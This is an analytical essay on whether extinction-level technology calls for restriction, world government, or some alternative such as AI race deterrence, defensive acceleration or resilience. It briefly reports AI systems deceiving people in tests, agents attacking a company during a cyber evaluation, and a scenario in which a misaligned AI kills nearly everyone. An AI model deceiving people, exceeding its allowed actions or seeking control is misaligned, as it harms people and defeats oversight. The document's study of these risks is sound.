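Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He treats it as one reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall and deliberately says almost nothing about their dangers. Readers often mistake the paper for a defence of world government and mass surveillance.

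He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer control of DNA synthesis. The global governance he has in mind would need only enough power to prevent the worst failures of cooperation. It wouldn't need a common tax system or a world parliament, and in theory one dominant superpower could provide it.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears. Countries can take decades to agree on anything important, whereas a dangerous discovery might spread within days. One option is to build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though Bostrom admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks engineers could reduce the danger by designing the system to require approval from several independent bodies before use.

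### Hu Jiaqi's Great Unification

The Chinese writer Hu Jiaqi draws the conclusion that Bostrom leaves open. Much of what circulates about Hu is paid promotion, so his argument has to stand on its own. In open letters to national leaders he argues roughly as follows:

1. Science keeps giving people more destructive power, and if it continues it will soon wipe out humanity, within two or three centuries at most and perhaps within this one.
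2. States compete, and technology decides which of them are strong and rich, so no state will hold it back.
3. Only a world government can hold it back, so humanity has to unite under one. Hu calls this the "Great Unification".

The world government would then strictly limit scientific research, seal away dangerous knowledge, and spread technologies already known to be safe, so that everyone could live in modest comfort. Hu wants the united society to be peaceful and uncompetitive, because competition drives people to take risks with technology.

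The second step resembles Einstein's argument about war, and the obstacle it describes is real. The collapse of the Baruch Plan is a good example. But the step is too strong as a general rule, since the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for its rivals.

The third step is incomplete because competition between states is only one reason people develop dangerous technology. American AI companies race against one another under a single government that could restrain them and mostly hasn't. A world government would have the power to stop the race, but its leaders might prefer the medicines and money the technology could bring. Hu has to assume they would share his estimate of the danger.

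Hu and Bostrom also disagree about what a world authority should do. Bostrom thinks good enough governance would make it safe to keep inventing, while Hu wants the authority to end most invention, which is close to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as a catastrophe. Someone could accept Hu's case for unification and still oppose ending most invention.

### Objections

#### Permanent tyranny

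In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the American economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could turn totalitarian and never fall. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died, partly because later leaders could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no freer, richer country to make its officials doubt the system. New technology could remove its remaining weaknesses, with surveillance exposing dissidents and longer lives for leaders postponing struggles over succession.

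Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. He admitted that these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

They still allow a rough comparison. Suppose that a thousand years of such rule would be as bad as extinction. Unification would then have to lower the risk of extinction over the next thousand years by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put extinction by 2100 at 1%. At a constant rate, that comes to about 12% over a thousand years, so even a world government that removed the whole risk wouldn't be worth it. The experts' 6% comes to about 55%, and a government that removed half of that would just about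 be worth it. (Nobody should expect the rate to stay constant for a thousand years. The point is only that both sides of the comparison are large.)

Supporters can reply that Caplan's 25% estimate covers every route to a single country, including conquest by a dictator. A federation with limited powers, courts and elections should be less likely to turn totalitarian. But those limits hold only if someone can resist the central government when it breaks them. Member states with strong armies could do so, but they could also go to war or secede. If they gave up their armies, they could no longer threaten the central government or defend themselves against it.

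Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has tried to escape this dilemma. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that people need protection both from anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and from hierarchy, where one ruler controls it. He wants states to bind one another so that neither they nor any central body can easily use the most destructive weapons. He calls this arrangement "negarchy". For nuclear weapons, it would mean much deeper arms control than in past treaties, without a world state.

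Deudney's model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states had given up fighting each other but kept their own militias, and the central government had only a small army. The model's weakness is that it ended in a war over secession that killed more than 600,000 people. It also suits nuclear weapons better than pathogens. Governments can watch one another's missiles, but his restraints wouldn't stop an individual with a laboratory unless each government also policed its own citizens very closely.

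#### Mistakes that nobody else can correct

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Most American families escaped because a US official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. If a single world regulator had made the German mistake, families in every country would have been exposed.

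Bostrom concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. A world authority could also be too cautious and ban something valuable, leaving no country where people could see its benefits.

Independent centres are less useful when one mistake can kill everyone. If each of 20 governments has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a fatal experiment, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. One world government with the same judgement would have a 1% chance. The thalidomide example supports having independent centres because the harm stayed mostly in the countries that sold the drug.

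This suggests centralising only the decisions whose worst results would affect everyone, and leaving the rest to states. A global agency for one technology would do that, but Hu's world government would centralise more. It is hard to identify in advance which decisions to centralise. The American planners of 1946 expected to revise their own list as science advanced, so they wanted the agency to lead the research.

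#### War on the way to unity

Even if a world government would be good, pursuing one could be a mistake if the attempt started the war it was meant to prevent. Russell's proposal clearly carried this risk, since the Soviet Union might have defied the threat behind it.

Unification by a dominant superpower would be no safer. Its rivals would see that they were about to lose their independence for ever, and would have a strong reason to attack while they still could. The attempt at unification would therefore recreate the "safe first strike" problem. A rival might also attack if it believed that another country was about to build an AI strong enough to rule the world.

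Supporters usually answer that states should unite by consent. The European Union grew from 6 members to 28 without a war, and when Britain voted to leave in 2016, nobody tried to stop it by force. But an authority over extinction-level technology can't easily grant its members the right to leave. Einstein judged the risk of civil war smaller than the risk of leaving states sovereign, but it is hard to know whether he was right, because states would still hold nuclear weapons during the transition.

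#### Infeasibility

Niebuhr gave the classic form of this objection in a 1949 essay, *The Illusion of World Government*. He argued, against the federalists, that governments can't create a community by issuing a constitution. People obey a government because they already share habits and loyalties, and he thought the world's peoples shared too few of them.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that two pressures push states to unite. Weapons become more destructive, which makes war more harmful for everyone. People and states also want others to recognise them as equals, which they can't be sure of while the strong remain free to attack the weak. Wendt expects the world to move in stages from isolated states, through a society with common rules, to collective security, in which an attack on one is treated as an attack on all. The last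 stage is a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, though it wouldn't need a single army or a world president. He guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years.

Wendt also disagrees with Caplan about tyranny. He thinks a despotic world state would be unstable, because people it refused to recognise as equals would keep fighting it. Caplan would presumably reply that they couldn't fight a regime that saw and heard everything. Who is right depends more on future surveillance technology than on the history of empires.

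Wendt's forecast offers little reassurance to those who want a world state as protection. It is hard to test over 200 years, and events since 2003 have not been encouraging, as Britain has left the European Union and the main nuclear arms treaties have lapsed. Even if Wendt is right about the timing, his world state would arrive between about 2100 and 2200, after the period that most estimates of extinction risk from AI and pathogens cover.

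A sudden disaster could speed up unification. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, people would accept measures they would never accept today. But he points out that all sides in the Cold War understood the nuclear danger for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

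## Whether restriction requires a world authority

Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a world government may want to ban the same technology, but they disagree about whether sovereign states can keep to a restriction that each would gain by breaking. If states can, a treaty may be enough; otherwise, only an authority above all of them could reliably enforce the restriction. Whether states can keep to it depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is.

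### An example with two states

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally strong states each choose whether to build a very powerful AI or to hold back. B is what a state gains by building alone, D is what the other loses by falling behind, and L is what each loses in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is p if one state builds and q if both do. A state then gets the following:

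| | Its rival holds back | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −D − pL |
| It builds | B − pL | −qL |

Let B and D be 10 and L be 100.

| Choices | Low danger (p = 0.05, q = 0.10) | High danger (p = 0.20, q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −15 | −30 |
| Both build | −10 | −25 |

When the danger is low and its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by building and 0 by holding back. If its rival builds, the state gets −10 by building and −15 by holding back. Building is better either way, so both states build and each gets −10, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

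When the danger is high, a state whose rival holds back would lose 10 by building, so it holds back too. If it expects the rival to build, it still builds, because −25 is better than −30. This is an assurance game, in which either mutual restraint or a race can last, depending on whether the states trust each other. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one-third.

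Only the probabilities differ between the two cases. The temptation to build alone disappears once p is above B/L, which is 10% here.

In the assurance game, verification may be enough, because each state wants to comply if it knows the other is complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is holding back still gains 5 by building, so it must face an expected penalty of more than 5. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 10. A world government could impose it, but so could a strong enough group of states by cutting off trade with the violator.

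People who disagree only about the probability of a catastrophe will therefore also disagree about which institutions are needed. Someone who puts the probability at 20% may think inspectors are enough, while someone who puts it at 5% will want enforcement too. The same disagreement is more dangerous between governments. If one government believes the low figures, it will build regardless, and a rival that believes the high figures will expect this and build too.

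### What models of the AI race assume

Published models of the race disagree mainly because they start from different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value their own power minus a share of their rival's. The formula has no term for a catastrophe, so states in the model have little reason to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the view that racing to superintelligence is extremely dangerous, and gets an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma.

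*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game between two countries. In its model, racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to some higher figure. The gain from racing is that increase multiplied by how much more coming first is worth than coming second. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared harm from a rushed AI, and an assurance game otherwise. For instance, if racing raises the chance from 50% to 70% and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, the gain is 20, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared harm is less than 20.

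Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this and disputes the assumption behind it. Judging by these models, he is right if the race is valuable and fairly safe, but not if governments come to think it is about as likely to ruin them as to make them dominant.

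#### The moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control gives both states a payoff of −C. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much of the prize goes to the winner, and how uncertain the technology is.

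In its first scenario the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty. For two evenly matched states, the model's formulas then give three ranges:

| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if each trusts the other |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

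More uncertainty and a smaller prize for the winner each lower both thresholds. If one state is far ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

These thresholds are low. A government that accepted the 15% risk and thought extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good would pause even if its rival raced. Governments that race presumably don't believe the 15%, but the model represents their view poorly because it assumes that the speed a state gains is proportional to the risk it takes. It therefore excludes a government that expects to race just as fast at a risk of only 1%, which is the kind of government a moratorium would have to persuade. Changing the formulas to include such a government raises the lower threshold from 1.6 to about 38.

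The model also leaves out third countries, repeated decisions, domestic politics and verification, and it assumes that the loser stops building. According to a footnote, a lack of verification could make a moratorium infeasible. The model therefore shows that self-interest could sustain a moratorium, but not that it would today. The work has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

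#### What changes when the race takes time

States can respond to each other over the years, which makes restraint easier because each can threaten to race permanently if the other does. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint if the final system is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint leaves both better off than mutual racing in the meantime. The threat works only if each state can detect the other's cheating, and it weakens as the final system approaches because less time is left for punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that verification slows a race during development but makes the last stage less stable.

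That paper also has the most pessimistic result, that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a greater risk of catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The two-state example shows how this can happen. If p and q are equal and a state is sure that its rival will build, the risk is the same whether or not it builds too, so it builds to avoid falling behind. The result therefore depends on the state being sure that its rival won't hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) concludes that adding the cumulative risks of AI to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

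*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The danger grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety research. At low risk both companies race, and at middling risk they may either race or slow down. At high risk the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even though no authority forces it to. However, if companies can hide their newest systems for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

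*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a model that can be used to work out how much early detection matters. It sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose that winning a race is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and a race ends in catastrophe 20% of the time. If the other side notices a violation at once, the violator has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If the other side notices so late that the violator has a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, more than keeping the agreement.

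### Many actors, cheap technology and poor verification

Restraint gets harder to sustain as the number of possible builders grows. In the high-danger version of the example, suppose that a catastrophe is equally likely whichever rival builds, and that each rival is independently 95% likely to hold back. To hold back itself, a state needs to be more than one-third confident that all of them will. That confidence is justified with 21 rivals but not with 22, even though each rival is very reliable.

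Cheap technology adds private laboratories and criminals to the list of builders. They aren't parties to any treaty, so governments have to police them.

| | Weapons-grade uranium | DNA synthesis | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Roughly a dozen states with enrichment plants | Thousands of laboratories, which can order DNA or make it | A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese |
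| What outsiders can see | Mines, large plants, purchases of special parts | Very little, apart from orders to suppliers | Data centres, power supplies, purchases of chips |
| How to hide it | Small underground centrifuge plants | An ordinary laboratory | Many small computing sites |

In 2017, Canadian scientists revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail, at a cost of about $100,000. Many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but not all do, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on a bench. A treaty could require every supplier to check. A world authority would still have to watch the same thousands of laboratories, so its main advantage would be the power to act against a country that refused to regulate its suppliers. Most governments have little reason to refuse, since they don't want terrorists to have smallpox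 either. (States that want biological weapons for themselves are another matter, as the Soviet programme showed.)

Large AI training runs are easier to see, but governments and companies have far stronger reasons to cheat.

#### Can inspectors check AI?

Inspectors can't yet tell whether an AI system is dangerous by examining it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes a simpler check of whether anyone is using AI chips for a large training run. Inspectors could ignore home computers and other machines too small for such a run.

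*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres through inspections, infrared satellite images and suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could also check building plans for secret rooms, as they do at nuclear sites, and question implausible claims, such as an AI company saying it used $1 billion worth of computing power for weather simulations. The main difficulty is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites.

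The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic, and consider plans for an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate fundamentally flawed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. AI is used throughout both the economy and the military, so checking what a model is for could mean seeing its algorithms and training data, which would expose commercial and military secrets.

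This objection is strong against rules about how states use AI, but weaker against a cap on the size of training runs, because inspectors would mainly need to know how many chips there are and roughly what they are being used for. A government may still regard that information as secret.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best test of what inspections can achieve without a world government. In force since 1970, it lets the five states that had tested a bomb by 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in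 the field last year, at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes. North Korea joined, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, because American promises to defend Germany, Japan and others also gave them less reason to build a bomb.

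The inspectors have often done better than the governments that had to act on their findings. In 1992 they discovered that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but governments failed to stop the programme. But in Iraq the inspectors missed a secret programme because they had mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers of access, though only in states that agree to them.

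#### Iran

Iran shows how enforcement without a world authority can go wrong. Before June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and war broke out again in February 2026. Iran says its programme is civilian and the attacks were illegal.

The inspectors have since been able to work only at the Bushehr power station. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but the inspectors knew how much enriched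 uranium Iran had before the bombing, and now nobody outside Iran can be sure where that uranium is.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Yeni Şafak reports that Russia and China voted against the agenda when the council met in October. They couldn't stop the meeting, but either country could veto sanctions. Baruch wanted to solve this problem in 1946 by abolishing the veto, and supporters of a world authority can fairly say that it remains.

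#### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NPT mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. A restriction on AI would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, the United States and China, which is more like asking the nuclear powers to disarm. They haven't disarmed, and that is part of why the treaty is under strain. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the 191 parties failed in May to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the treaty's foundations "are cracking".

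The NPT can also survive some failures: four states outside it have nuclear weapons, and humanity has not gone extinct. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a regime that let four states build one would be nearly useless. The NPT is therefore encouraging evidence that a regime can limit the number of builders, but only weakly supports the claim that one can stop them all.

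### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Its members have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

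The protocol got countries to take part without a world authority by changing what each stood to gain. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became expensive. Poor countries got extra time and, from 1991, money from a fund that rich countries pay into. In terms of the two-state example, the trade rules lowered the gain from building and the fund lowered the cost of holding back.

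The protocol also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. A technology is unusually easy to police when its use leaves traces in the air worldwide, even if the factories are hidden.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because the incentives differ. CFCs had little military value, manufacturers could develop substitutes, and a country that kept using them gained no lasting power over the others. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. Governments that expect AI to make them rich and dominant have much stronger reasons to keep developing it. Ozone damage also built up over decades, so discovering a violation after several years was soon enough, but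 with AI that might be far too late.

The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade rules and payments can keep almost every state complying with a restriction when the temptation to cheat is modest. It doesn't show that these measures would be strong enough to restrict AI, though controls on the supply of chips could work in a similar way.

### Can restriction wait for unification?

Hu Jiaqi argues that states must unite before they can restrain technology. The obvious objection is that this would take too long, since even the world state Wendt predicts would probably arrive too late. Rabinowitch's similar warning about the atomic bomb proved right, as states entered an arms race without forming a world government.

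Supporters of unification can reply that states needn't choose, because partial agreements may build towards a wider authority. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community, and required members only to halve CFC production. Its members later agreed to phase out CFCs completely and added other gases to the treaty. Six countries pooled their coal and steel industries in 1951, and their agreement grew into the European Union. Agreements on AI could start small too. Vaynman and Volpe propose "AI cartels" of leading states and companies that would set common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. The American–Chinese talks of 2026 are at most an early step of this kind.

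The reply is sound but incomplete, because growth of this kind is slow and not guaranteed. The treaty on European union came 41 years after the coal and steel agreement, and member states still command their own armies. The United States and Russia have fewer agreed limits on their nuclear weapons than they once did. A partial agreement on AI would therefore have to reduce the danger even if no world authority followed.

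It could also make a stronger agreement less likely by easing public fear. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fear of fallout faded, the tests continued underground, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986.

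## Alternatives to both restriction and unification

Some people take the danger of extinction seriously but want neither a halt to technology nor a world authority. Supporters of restriction have to show that the danger is likely enough, that slowing down reduces it, that the restriction can be kept in place, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Supporters of unification also have to show that nothing short of an authority above all states would work. Each alternative rejects at least one of these claims.

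### Staying ahead of less careful rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known case for staying ahead. He expects superintelligence soon and thinks China will build it if the United States holds back. He therefore wants American laboratories to build it first, with far better protection against spies. He argues that a large enough lead would let them slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety.

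In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead by controlling the supply of advanced chips and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* likewise argues that the West must keep control of the technology's direction and must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

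This position denies that a restriction can hold, since only the careful developers would obey it. It also denies that the world needs a common authority, since a leading coalition could manage the danger itself. (If the lead became overwhelming, though, the coalition would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so supporters may be closer to unification than they intend.)

The plan depends on the leader using its lead for safety. A company that slows down gives up revenue, and a government that slows down has to trust its own estimate of how far behind the rival is. The lead may also be too short. If it is only six months, the estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, safety research in Li Gan's scenario would have to be at least 72% as productive as he assumed (17.2 months of work in 24 months). With a 12-month delay, 57% would be enough.

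Rivals who see the leader speeding up have a reason to speed up too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore recommends deterrence and specific forms of cooperation instead of racing. Amodei has moved partly towards this position. His 2026 plan keeps the chip restrictions on China but adds limits on how fast the leaders may go, so he no longer relies only on keeping the lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

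In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It would work roughly like this:

1. One state starts building an AI that might let it dominate the world, or that might escape its control.
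2. Its rivals consider either outcome intolerable.
3. They spy on the project, then secretly spoil its training runs. If that fails, they attack its power supply or bomb its data centres.
4. The first state expects all this, so it doesn't try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centres. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid.

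MAIM is based on the view that AI is dangerous and that holding it back would help. On this view, a restriction can hold without agreement between states, and states can be restrained without a common authority, contrary to a central claim of the case for unification.

The main difficulty is that sabotage has to come before the AI is finished, so a government must decide when an ordinary training run has become a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss. Suppose bombing a rival's data centre would certainly work but would bring retaliation with a harm of 30, and that falling under the rival's power would be a harm of 100. The attacker gains by bombing once it thinks a bid for dominance is more than 30% likely. A company training a commercial model could easily look that suspicious, which is why MAIM needs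 so much transparency.

*Against racing to AGI* partly supports deterrence, because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it doubts that deterrence could halt AI for good, and it warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, only the threat of missiles would be left.

Sabotage damaged Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The bombing of 2025 did more damage, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. China and the United States would each take a much greater risk by bombing the other, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

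### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out a third alternative in his essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has mostly been good for people, but wants to choose which technologies to speed up. He calls his view "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

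Buterin argues that people can stay both safe and free where defence is easier than attack, as the Swiss have behind their mountains, but need a strong ruler to protect them where attack is easier. Technology can shift this balance, so he wants to pay for inventions that protect people without giving anyone power over them. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI when you fear government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) divides these inventions into four groups: physical protection against large attacks, defences against disease, protection for computers, and tools that help people judge what is true.

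Buterin's approach resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin is more confident that adequate defences will be developed. He therefore denies that a world without strong global policing will eventually destroy itself. He also thinks the drawbacks of restriction and unification are too great, because both concentrate power.

Buterin doesn't reject every restriction. Wiblin and Harris described him in 2024 as opposed to slowing or pausing AI, but in January 2025 he proposed a way to do so in an emergency. Bitcoinist reports that the measure would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The hardware would prevent anyone from authorising one device without authorising all the others, so no government could exempt itself. This would effectively be a moratorium, although Buterin would keep it in reserve while the defences are built.

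One weakness, which Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is that Buterin doesn't say how markets would have to change to pay for defensive technology. Clean air in a railway station protects everyone who walks through it, including people who paid nothing, so companies will supply too little of it. Governments can make up the shortfall, as they do with sewers, but that takes taxes and years of building.

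A more serious objection is that dispersed defences may fail against an AI much more capable than the people and systems defending against it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, such an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in this scenario has almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks that by the time AI can design a perfect plague, it should also have helped people build much better protection.

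In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter replies that weaker AIs may be misaligned without disaster, but the most powerful ones may not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the original scenario, reasonably challenged Buterin to write his own version and show where events would diverge. Buterin shows that the scenario neglects defence, but he does not show that defences would be ready in time. Building air filters into millions of buildings takes longer than copying a computer program. Past successes are only partly reassuring, because people fixed smog and ozone depletion after living with the damage for years.

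Buterin still argues for steering technology. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, on whether such steering is possible, or even desirable.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the AI extinction scenarios themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it.

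They call a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal whether the war will happen.

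Their main reason for doubt is that organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given control of a factory. They accept that some AI systems already deceive people in tests, but regard this as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect the deception.

The Hugging Face incident complicates this argument. The research group METR reported in August 2026 that the agents attacked the company during a cyber evaluation. A dangerous system may therefore do harm while people are still deciding whether to trust it. However, the agents did fail the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and the failure was survivable, so people could learn from it.

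#### Why they reject non-proliferation

Non-proliferation here means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, chip export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't work for long, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Enforcement would need ever more intrusive surveillance.

They also think it would make people less safe. If most products relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could expose them all, just as worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Fewer outsiders would be able to do safety research. Defenders would lose useful tools, while a determined attacker could still train their own model.

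They would put the defences where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, calls for hospitals, schools and power grids to get the kind of security testing that technology companies already have. They are most suspicious of measures that take effect before any harm is proven, burden people who didn't cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking.

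They therefore deny that anyone has shown the danger from misaligned AI to be likely enough to justify restriction. They accept that misuse is a danger, but argue that a restriction could not be maintained and would do more harm than good. They support international cooperation, but a world authority over AI would have every feature they object to in non-proliferation.

#### The objections

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first. The pace matters because resilience takes time to build. Hospitals could prepare if AI took decades to become dangerous, but most couldn't if it took two years.

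The two sides also can't simply compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging competition and releasing open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so their advice will not reassure somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Their other measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, help on either view.

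### An engineered pandemic

Suppose a small group uses AI to design an airborne virus that spreads before people feel ill. Each infected person infects six others, and each round of infection takes five days.

#### Before the release

Careful developers with a lead could make their best models refuse to help, guard them against theft, and give vaccine researchers early access. This fails once an equally capable model becomes public. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and public ones at a few months at most. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, even though their makers knew which virus to target.

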